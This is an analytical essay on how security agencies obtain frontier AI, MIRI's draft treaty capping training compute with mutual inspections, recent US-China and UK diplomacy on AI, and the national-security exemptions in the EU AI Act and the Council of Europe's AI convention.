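### Who builds frontier models now

State security bodies mostly buy the most capable AI, as the Pentagon does from Anthropic and its rivals, though one might expect the most dangerous AI actors to build it. Two companies, Palantir and Amazon Web Services, also supplied the secure systems that let Claude run on classified networks, under a 2024 deal that Fortune described.

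The dispute with Anthropic showed how much the US military depends on its suppliers. The military was using Claude in operations in Iran when the Pentagon set out to replace it, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Bloomberg that just beginning the transition would take more than a month. Anonymous insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Anthropic's AI was far better for warfare than any rival's and that the others might need months to come close. The insiders may have had an interest in the outcome, but a department with a comparable model of its own would not have depended on a supplier in this way.

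The Genesis Mission is an obvious example of a state AI programme. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) describes it as an effort led by the Energy Department to double scientific productivity within a decade, and the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists national security among its official aims. Yet the programme relies on companies in almost every part. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Palantir among the signatories. Reflection AI, a startup that makes open-weight models, became a model provider to the national laboratories in May 2026, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

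By October 2026, technology companies had put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into the Genesis consortium, according to Wilkinson (2026), *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. A few months earlier, the Energy Department had set aside $293 million for research teams, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The companies' contribution is about eight times as large, but it consists of their own products, which they valued themselves. The research teams use a platform that gives them access to frontier models through a gateway. A promotional video told scientists to pick a model, generate a key and start working.

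Genesis is also producing its own model, Genesis-Science-1, but a company is training it. Arcee AI (2026) announced that it would find the computing power, prepare the data, and do the pre-training and post-training. Government scientists supply approved material, write realistic research tasks and check the results. The project is nearly the opposite of a secret weapons project, since the company plans to publish the weights and the model will have no blanket access to the department's systems.

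The less open part of Genesis includes work by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, on classified AI development and advanced model capabilities (Jamison 2026, *The Genesis Mission*). According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, the Genesis models team draws on all 17 national laboratories and builds on industry's advances. This suggests that the team adapts existing models more than it trains new ones from scratch, though this is a guess about the classified work because the public descriptions are brief.

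Defence research agencies tend to fund specialised systems, which can be lethal without being near the frontier of AI capability. In 2023, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had software fly a modified F-16 in mock combat against a crewed one. The software had learned in simulation and was very different from a general-purpose model.

China's state institutes have done more general-purpose work. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The US government put the academy on a trade blacklist in 2025, along with other organisations that it accused of serving customers close to China's military industry. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Llama,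 an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Since then the best-known Chinese models have come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, though these companies could also be working with the army.

A government can train a large model. In 2023 a state research institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, though weaker than the best closed ones. It is harder to say whether any government is doing better in secret. Relying on expert judgement rather than inspections, Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist. They expected that to change if governments came to see superintelligence as decisive.

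### Danger in use and danger in development

The case against security bodies is mostly about how they use AI, so private companies' lead in developing it does not refute the case. An agency that wants to read everyone's messages or choose targets faster can do so with a model it has bought, or with a much smaller one. For this kind of harm, security bodies are the most dangerous AI actors, at least where courts and legislatures are weak.

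Some dangers arise before any customer uses a model. Developers might lose control of it during testing, thieves might steal its weights, or it might have a dangerous ability that nobody checked for. Today these risks arise mainly at a few private companies. A government could therefore apply rules for frontier training to most of the important work without first having to police itself. MIRI's fear of a handful of people in control also concerns those companies.

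Exempting security bodies from a law on AI development currently leaves little development unregulated, provided the law still covers the companies that supply them. Exempting them from a law on AI use matters more, because they are the users with the most weapons.

The two kinds of danger overlap. A customer as big as the Pentagon can change what its suppliers build. Retraining a commercial model on secret files is a form of development, and it can happen inside an agency that civilian examiners aren't allowed to visit. The nuclear security laboratories have classified data, powerful computers and partnerships with most of the leading AI companies, so they could move from adapting models to training them without the public noticing much change.

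## The case for governments checking one another

Anyone who wants AI policed has to trust the state's security bodies or find another enforcer. Governments could reduce the need for trust by checking one another. If each government can inspect the others and punish a breach, it doesn't need to believe their promises. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in the last years of the Cold War, when each sent officers to check the other's missile sites.

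Suppose a state would gain G from a secret AI project that succeeded, and would lose C if other states caught the project in time and punished it. If they catch it with probability p, the state's expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pC, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + C). To deter cheating, inspectors must therefore catch more than half of secret projects if the gain equals the penalty, and more than nine in ten if the gain is nine times the penalty. Inspections raise p, and the threat of sanctions or force raises C, but a government that expects superintelligence to win all its future wars will consider G very large.

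In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI turned this approach into a full treaty text with commentary on each article. They want to halt work on superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They call their numbers best guesses for negotiators to revise and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

### What the draft would limit

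Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by their abilities. Nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they propose limiting computing power instead.

| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
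| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Banned | More than ten weeks |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no developer could legally repeat that run. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further. The low limit leaves a margin for better algorithms, which can produce equally capable models with less compute.

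A developer must report a training run for a model in the middle band before starting it. The coalition's technical staff can then examine all the code and training data under supervision, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing at the site.

The rule on chips makes the rule on training enforceable. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters and must update the register at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and can run permitted models on them. Smaller sets can stay where they are, but nobody may link or move them to evade the monitors.

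Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, police and regulators in each country would look for undeclared clusters, and foreign intelligence agencies would check their work with satellites, sales records, informers and other methods. The agreement wouldn't require governments to spy on one another, because Scher and colleagues expect them to do so anyway. Signatories would promise not to hide prohibited work from each other's satellites and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The coalition's technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, and each would make its own assessment.

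A government that suspected a breach would first ask the other side for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the coalition approved the visit, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Penalties would usually start with trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a government could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and in an emergency it could skip the milder steps. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions on which it would stop. A state that left the agreement would have to give up or disable its clusters during a 12-month notice period and could still face attack afterwards.

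### Military and government projects

The draft has no military exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act. Each government promises not to conduct banned training itself and to stop everyone else in its jurisdiction from doing so. An intelligence agency's model is therefore subject to the same limits as a company's, and the agency's data centres must be registered if they exceed the 16-chip limit.

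Military sites would, however, get less intrusive inspections. Article VII lets the technical body vary its methods according to how likely a site is to be doing AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, even in data centres that have nothing to do with AI. They still insist on verification that these sites aren't doing dangerous work, and they concede that other countries may find the special treatment unfair.

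This concession puts the lightest physical checks where a government would be most likely to hide a project. Scher and colleagues warn that foreign intelligence services may not be able to see inside military facilities, which is one reason they want to protect whistleblowers. Automated monitoring can't yet fill the gap. The researchers think chips that could resist tampering by a hostile state are probably two to five years of research away. Under their fallback rule, if the technical body can't establish what a set of chips is doing, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors have to confirm that they stay off. Military sites aren't exempt, though an agency using the chips for intelligence work would surely fight the rule.

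The technical body could also allow larger training runs for particular purposes. The listed examples are safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The body's director could add other activities judged to be safe, but either Washington or Beijing could veto an addition. Military work isn't on the list, but the two governments could agree to allow some.

Military uses of existing AI would barely change. An army could still choose targets with models it already had, and a security service could still use them to read intercepted messages. Either could probably also build single-task systems, because the ban on research covers only work that advances general-purpose AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Anyone more worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance than about superintelligence would need a different treaty.

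### Whether to exempt one official project

Some earlier proposals would have kept a single project going. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would develop advanced AI while its member states banned such work everywhere else. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has argued for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together.

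A joint project gives governments less reason to race, because no member falls behind the others by joining. Governments may also accept a ban more readily if they still expect to share in the medicines and other benefits of advanced AI. Scientists from rival countries who work in the same building can watch one another.

Critics answer that a dangerous system is just as dangerous when an international body builds it. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make advanced AI share human values.

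That answer is convincing if the main danger is that the builders will lose control. A joint project without rivals could take more time over safety, but that helps only if the builders use the time to solve the problem before going ahead. If the main danger is that one country will use AI to dominate the rest, shared control removes much of it. An official project would also make cheating easier. Its scientists would learn to build the systems that the treaty banned elsewhere, then take that knowledge home. Anyone who copied its weights would have the finished model without a large training run that inspectors could detect.

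MIRI's plan could eventually allow a joint project. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the ban, including years of successful alignment research and a globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. They want the safety research to succeed before a joint project starts, whereas MAGIC would open its laboratory when the ban begins.

### Whether rivals would open their doors

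The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks an agreement like this would never get started. In an article in *Telecommunications Policy*, its researchers argued that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the EU don't trust one another enough to stop. They doubted that any of these governments would want rivals to inspect its advanced software and hardware. Each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and the others could not force a large power to comply even if they caught it.

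The group repeated the argument in June 2026, after Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It drew on its own failure to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It learned from that experience that the obstacle is getting rival states to commit to the institution, rather than working out what to do. States are unlikely to commit if membership means giving up data or a competitive advantage.

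Supporters of a treaty reply that rivals have accepted inspections before. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier draft, cited the Soviet–American arms treaties and international inspections of nuclear plants. He claimed only that these precedents make an AI treaty thinkable, and warned against treating it as routine. Some of the precedents also show how to limit what an inspector learns. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors at a former missile factory could weigh the trucks that came out and X-ray some of them, but couldn't enter the factory. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise measure its power use, heat and network traffic from outside. They could also repeat a sample of its declared work on other chips to check whether the results matched.

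This reply works better for chips than for code. A rival learns little about how to build missiles or chips from a count of them. Approving a medium-sized training run is much more intrusive, because inspectors need to see the code and data, which may be the most valuable things the developer owns. Enforcing the outright ban on larger runs requires less disclosure, since a site with no large training runs has no such code to inspect.

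Scher also admitted that the comparison with earlier treaties has limits. Companies make most AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. More powerful AI is more useful as well as more dangerous, and leaders don't yet regard it as they regard nerve gas. He put the annual market for the chemicals restricted by the 1987 Montreal Protocol at around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. Annual sales and share value aren't directly comparable, but few people would dispute that the AI industry has far more to lose.

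His strongest answer to the incentive problem is that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that its makers couldn't control would kill them along with everyone else. In the arithmetic above, G would be negative, and a leader who believed this would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. But a leader who thought the country's own scientists could control the system would expect an enormous gain. The reply to the Internet Governance Project therefore depends on governments coming to share MIRI's view of the danger, and Scher and colleagues accept that Washington and Beijing did not share it in mid-2025.

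### Who would police Washington and Beijing

For countries that refuse to join, MIRI relies mainly on the shortage of chips. Members would get access to the coalition's computing for approved uses, and poorer members would get help with the costs. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members could refuse to import their AI services. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to manufacture the most advanced chips. It still worries that a single reckless outsider could undo everyone's restraint. This leverage is good against a small country but nearly useless against the two founders, who would have most of the world's chips.

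The founders, the United States and China, would also run the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council. The council would set policy and the budget, and could appoint and recall the head of the technical body. It would act only by consensus, and challenge inspections would need its approval, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. A formal finding that either had broken the agreement would apparently need the same consensus. Individual inspectors would also need the approval of the government they were inspecting. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it.

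A veto wouldn't settle the matter, because it would look suspicious and the other government would still have its own spies, its inspectors at declared sites and all the technical body's data. Neither government would need the council's permission for sanctions or even an attack, since Article XII leaves that decision to each signatory and the council reviews it afterwards. In practice, the two powers would restrain each other mostly by threats made outside the council. Signatories would promise not to treat a properly limited strike as a provocation, but it is hard to imagine that promise surviving a Chinese attack on a data centre in Virginia or an American attack on one in Guizhou.

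Smaller countries would have less protection. They could ask for an inspection, and the council could invite them to its discussions, but they would have no vote. If the United States bombed a data centre in a third country on weak evidence, it could block any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the council, but under consensus each new member would add another veto. Removing the accused member's vote wouldn't help while the council has only two members, because the accuser would be the sole judge.

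The agreement would bring security bodies' AI development under a treaty for the first time, but it would also give those bodies a new reason to spy and permission to launch strikes.

### What governments have agreed so far

Scher and colleagues expect countries to approach a full agreement in stages, beginning with joint declarations and some sharing of information. Countries would then add secure channels between officials, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The two powers would test ways of verifying each other's chip use only in the third stage. Current diplomacy is near the beginning of this process.

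During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they established a formal dialogue that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Under the two governments' nearly identical statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a separate channel will handle AI incidents. That channel can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it depends on each government being honest about its own accidents, and neither statement provides for anyone to check.

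Trump seemed to want no more than that. He told reporters after the September summit that the United States led China by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a little more ambitious in November, when he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing a test method could make both countries' models safer, but neither government would learn from it whether the other had used the method on its military models.

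The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This is the only recent understanding that deals directly with the armed forces. The Chinese account was vaguer. According to the Xinhua report used in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but did not specifically mention military decisions.

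Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking would be difficult even with inspectors. A person who approves every target a machine suggests, at one a second, is still involved in the decision, and nobody outside the command centre could distinguish that person from a careful reviewer.

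On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 countries will sign in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI benefits the public. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the UK's AI Security Institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

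*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek account of a Politico analysis, reports that few people know what form the compact will take and that it would need American and Chinese approval. Washington's approval looks doubtful. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Unlike the agreements between Washington and Beijing, the compact includes a form of checking, but its independent experts would examine developers. None of the four guardrails provides for one government to inspect another, or mentions military and intelligence projects.

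## What the European exemptions cover

No international agreement yet limits what governments' security bodies may build with AI, so any limits come from national or regional law. In most of Europe, the broadest such law is the EU's AI Act, which excludes most security work. How much it excludes depends on the wording of one paragraph, on how a court that has read similar wording narrowly would interpret it, and on facts that governments keep secret.

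### The wording of Article 2(3)

*Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act sets the law's scope. Its third paragraph preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. It exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", with or without modification and "regardless of the type of entity" involved. It also exempts systems kept outside the EU if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes.

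The words "where and in so far" make the exclusion depend on purpose, not on the product or the agency using it. The Act does not apply to an army that uses an image-analysis program to find enemy vehicles, but it does apply to a city that uses the same program to find badly parked cars.

The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exemption. Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, shows how lawmakers meant it to work. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but judges use them to interpret the articles. A company that sells one system to both soldiers and civilian or police customers must make it comply with the Act, although the soldiers may use it without following the Act's rules. An army can also buy a product designed for shops and use it free of those rules, whether or not it modifies the product.

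The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" broadens the exemption, so a private contractor that runs a system for an intelligence service is as exempt as the service itself.

The legal basis is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The recital also justifies the military exemption on the ground that public international law is the better framework for lethal force, and the national-security exemption by reference to the agencies' operational needs and national rules. The laws of war bind every European army, but national rules on intelligence work vary by country.

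Constantino and van der Linden use the Netherlands as an example in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (2025). The country's 2017 intelligence law requires its services to use accurate, complete data and trustworthy algorithms, which comes close to what the AI Act would require of them without the exemption. A member state with a poor record and a weaker intelligence law gets the same exemption.

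### How the clause widened

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, where the governments negotiate, added national security to the text. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a rights group in The Hague, compared the two versions in its *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* and proposed a third. It wanted to limit the military exclusion to operations by military forces under the EU's foreign and security policy, and to keep any national-security exemption subject to EU law. It also noted that the EU treaties don't define "military purposes", and asked whether the term would cover a peacekeeping force that scanned the faces of a crowd. The final Act doesn't define the term either.

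France pressed hardest for the wider exemption. Minutes obtained by journalists and reported in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) show the French representative telling the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, the Council's negotiating text of November 2022 already exempted military, defence and national-security AI, as several member states had wished. Parliament's text had no national-security exclusion, and a source in the Parliament told the journalists that "this battle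 was one of the toughest and we lost it".

The minutes are good evidence of who wanted the clause, but the journalists' account of its effects is less reliable. They write that police with national-security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations, but under the recital, the Act covers law enforcement and public security. A police force would have to show that it was monitoring a demonstration only to protect national security, and how hard that is depends on how a court interprets "national security".

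### The court's narrower reading

In October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. French law also made the companies automatically analyse their networks for connections that might point to terrorism. The judgment is named after La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group that challenged the rules.

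France and eight other governments argued that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications didn't apply to laws whose purpose was national security. The judges disagreed, interpreting the directive's exclusion of "activities of the State" to mean things the state does itself. If an intelligence service intercepts messages with its own equipment and imposes no duty on any company, national law governs, together with the European Convention on Human Rights. If the state orders a company to store or analyse data, the company's work stays under EU law. Article 4(2) of the Treaty didn't change this, because a national-security purpose alone cannot make EU law inapplicable.

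The AI Act drops this distinction by exempting the contractor along with the agency. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the clause therefore contradicts the court's case law, which ranks above the Act. She describes the clause as the governments' response to losing in court in 2020. In 2021 they tried to put nearly the same wording into a proposed privacy regulation, which the Commission has since withdrawn.

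The judgment also contains the best answer to her argument. The judges compared the directive with an older data-protection law that had excluded security work whoever carried it out, and they accepted that the directive covered more. In 2006 the court had ruled that the older law did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government for counterterrorism. Article 2(3) of the AI Act resembles the older law much more than the directive, so the court could well decide that lawmakers were free to leave contractors out. But the judgment undermines the claim that the Treaty obliged them to. Constantino and van der Linden draw the same conclusion, which means the exclusion was a political choice that a later law could narrow.

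An exempt contractor still has legal duties. As Vogiatzoglou explains, EU data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights continue to apply when a private company handles personal data for a security agency, or when the agency's data came from such a company. The exemption removes the AI Act's duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Neither set of rules covers an exempt system that processes no personal data, such as one that counts tanks in satellite images.

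The 2020 judgment also gave the first EU-wide definition of national security: protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Ordinary crime and threats to public order don't qualify, even when they are serious. A government may order companies to keep everyone's records only while it faces a serious, genuine threat that is present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it. The judges set similar conditions for the automated analysis.

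This definition is easier to apply to an order than to a product. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines public security in almost the same terms, and that the two differ partly in how specific and immediate the threat is. A manufacturer can't know how specific or immediate a threat will be when it sells the software. ECNL adds that developers won't build one tool for investigating drug gangs and another for bomb threats.

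Terrorism is the hardest case because the AI Act also has its own rule for it. Article 5, which lists banned uses, allows police to scan faces live in public places to prevent a terrorist attack, but only under strict conditions. That rule would be pointless if Article 2(3) exempted every counterterrorism operation as national security. In 2020 the judges rejected the governments' reading of the privacy directive partly because it would have left one of the directive's provisions with no practical effect. They would probably reject this reading of Article 2(3) for the same reason, and hold that the Act covers most police counterterrorism work.

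### One face-recognition system and four customers

Suppose a company makes software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. It sells the software to an army, then to an intelligence service, then to the border police. Later the army lends its copy to a city's police. The table shows what the Act requires at each step, with a general-purpose model added for comparison.

| Customer and use | Does the AI Act apply? | Duties in December 2026 | Later duties |
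|---|---|---|---|
| Army, for military purposes | No | None | None |
| Intelligence service, for national security | No | None | None |
| Border police, for border checks | Yes, to the maker and the police | Article 5 bans; support for staff training | High-risk duties from December 2027, or by August 2030 for older systems |
| City police, with the army's copy | Yes, to the police | The same, including limits on live scanning in public | High-risk duties, probably including the maker's |
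| Defence ministry, licensing a general-purpose model already on sale in the EU | Yes, to the model's developer | Documentation, copyright policy and, for the largest models, safety tests | The same |

As long as the army is the only customer, neither it nor the maker has any duty under the Act. The exemption still applies if the maker also sells to the intelligence service, provided the service uses the software only for national security. But some intelligence services also investigate ordinary crime. France's domestic intelligence agency, for example, has police powers, and the Act would apply if its officers used the software to find a murder suspect.

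The sale to the border police makes the maker subject to the Act. Identifying people at a distance by their faces is a high-risk use, the Act's category for uses that are lawful but dangerous enough to need detailed rules. The maker will have to manage risks, train the software on suitable data, write technical documentation, keep logs, allow for human oversight and put the product through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements before sale. Gates that only confirm that travellers match their own passports don't count as high-risk in this way. The army and the intelligence service can keep using the software as before. The maker could avoid changing the army's version by selling two products, although Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate line for security customers would be profitable.

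Most of the ban on live scanning also does not apply to border police. The ban covers law enforcement in publicly accessible places, and another of the Act's recitals excludes border-control areas from that category. In November 2023, Greece's ambassador had demanded an explicit exclusion for border zones, according to Maggiore and colleagues.

The exclusion does not cover the loan to the city police. Under Recital 24, even temporary use outside the exempt purposes brings a system under the Act, and whoever puts it to the new use must make it comply. The ban on live scanning applies immediately. The police may scan a street in real time only to find victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in 16 listed kinds of crime. They also need a national law that permits it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a court or an independent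 authority.

Once the high-risk rules start, the police would also need documentation that only the maker could have written. The Act normally obliges the maker to help a customer who puts a product to a high-risk use, unless the maker clearly specified that the product must not be changed into a high-risk system. Even without such a statement, a defence contractor could argue that Article 2(3) exempts it. The training data may be secret too. In Besliu (2026), *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Aljosa Ajanovic of the campaign group EDRi argues that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data or trained the system. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that military procurement and certification standards are "de facto mandatory". Those standards may make the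 software reliable, but they were not designed to protect a city's residents from misidentification or discrimination.

The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint defence research, has put €18 million into a project on AI for armies with little training data and €13.5 million into one on managing cyberattacks on military networks. Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track such systems once the projects end, even if they move into civilian use, so the city police would have to recognise and report their own change of use.

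### Systems and models

Article 2(3) refers to AI systems. The Act treats general-purpose models separately, as components from which companies build systems. Its definitions in the European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) also distinguish the two, where a "provider" develops a system or a model and "placing on the market" means making either available in the EU for the first time.

A company that already sells a model in the EU keeps its duties under the AI Act when it licenses the model to a defence ministry. It must document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this group. These duties began in August 2025, but companies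 have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. Whatever the ministry builds on the model for military use is exempt.

It is less clear whether the exclusion in Article 2(3) covers a model that a company makes only for a defence ministry. Read literally, it doesn't, because it mentions only "systems", while the nearby exemption for scientific research mentions both "systems" and "models". The company would then owe the ordinary duties if it placed the model on the EU market. The ministry's lawyers would answer that the first part of Article 2(3) protects the state's powers over national security in general, and that it would be odd to exempt a weapon but regulate its main component. The literal reading seems to fit the text better, but a regulator might hesitate to rely on it to demand a defence contractor's training records.

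A ministry that trained its own model and kept it to itself would probably have no obligations, because it would not be putting the model on the market. So the EU already has something close to an operations-only exemption for frontier models from commercial developers.

### What the delay of 2026 changes

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation amends several paragraphs of Article 2 but not the third, so the security exclusion is exactly as wide as before. The regulation changes the rules for AI systems outside that exclusion.

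The high-risk rules for uses such as face recognition were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. Lawmakers said they delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. Until the new dates, police and border agencies have few duties under the Act beyond the bans, so an intelligence service gains less from its exemption than it will later.

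If the first unit of a model lawfully reaches the EU market before the new deadline, that unit and later ones of the same design get a grace period. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so face-recognition software that border police buy in the autumn of 2027 could run for almost three years without meeting the high-risk rules. The lawmakers didn't address whether a sale to an army counts as the first unit. A maker might claim that it does and use a 2026 military contract to delay compliance for police versions first sold in 2028. A regulator could reply that a sale outside the Act can't qualify a system for a grace period under it.

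The EU's own large migration and policing databases have a separate exemption until the end of 2030. *Automating Authority*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists it among several concessions to police and border agencies, including secret registration of their AI systems. Statewatch obtained a document in which an informal group of senior police officers took credit for "important changes" to the governments' position. Much of the freedom that European police have under the Act comes from these provisions and would remain if Article 2(3) were repealed.

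### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. Governments that join the convention agree to make AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. For national security, a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention, on the understanding that its activities respect international law, including human rights law, and its democratic institutions.

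The convention's exemption is in some ways broader than the AI Act's. It covers activities "related to" national-security interests and lacks the AI Act's qualifier "exclusively". Constantino and van der Linden note that a December 2023 draft would have exempted only "essential" interests; the final text omits that word. However, the convention's exemption is optional and has a condition, while the AI Act's has none. The condition mostly restates existing duties. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, so someone wrongly profiled by an intelligence service could take the state to the court in Strasbourg with or without the AI treaty.

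Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to firms acting for them, but may instead use "other appropriate measures" for other firms. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Ukraine chose this option in May 2025.

The convention had not entered into force by the summer of 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May, and counted 21 signatories a month later. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention enters into force at least three months after it has five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. At the end of June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no date of entry into force for the EU. The EU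 plans to carry out the convention through the AI Act and other existing laws, so ratification is unlikely to add any duties for European security bodies.

### Uses under the security label

France has the longest public record. Its 2015 Intelligence Act created the automated analysis that the Court of Justice later examined. Prabu and Wisniak report in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (2026) that the authorities have since extended it to websites, messaging apps and web searches, and that a 2024 law allows an experimental algorithm to look for foreign interference. A French parliamentary committee called such interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". Calling the threat lasting is hard to reconcile with the court's case law, which requires emergency measures to be temporary.

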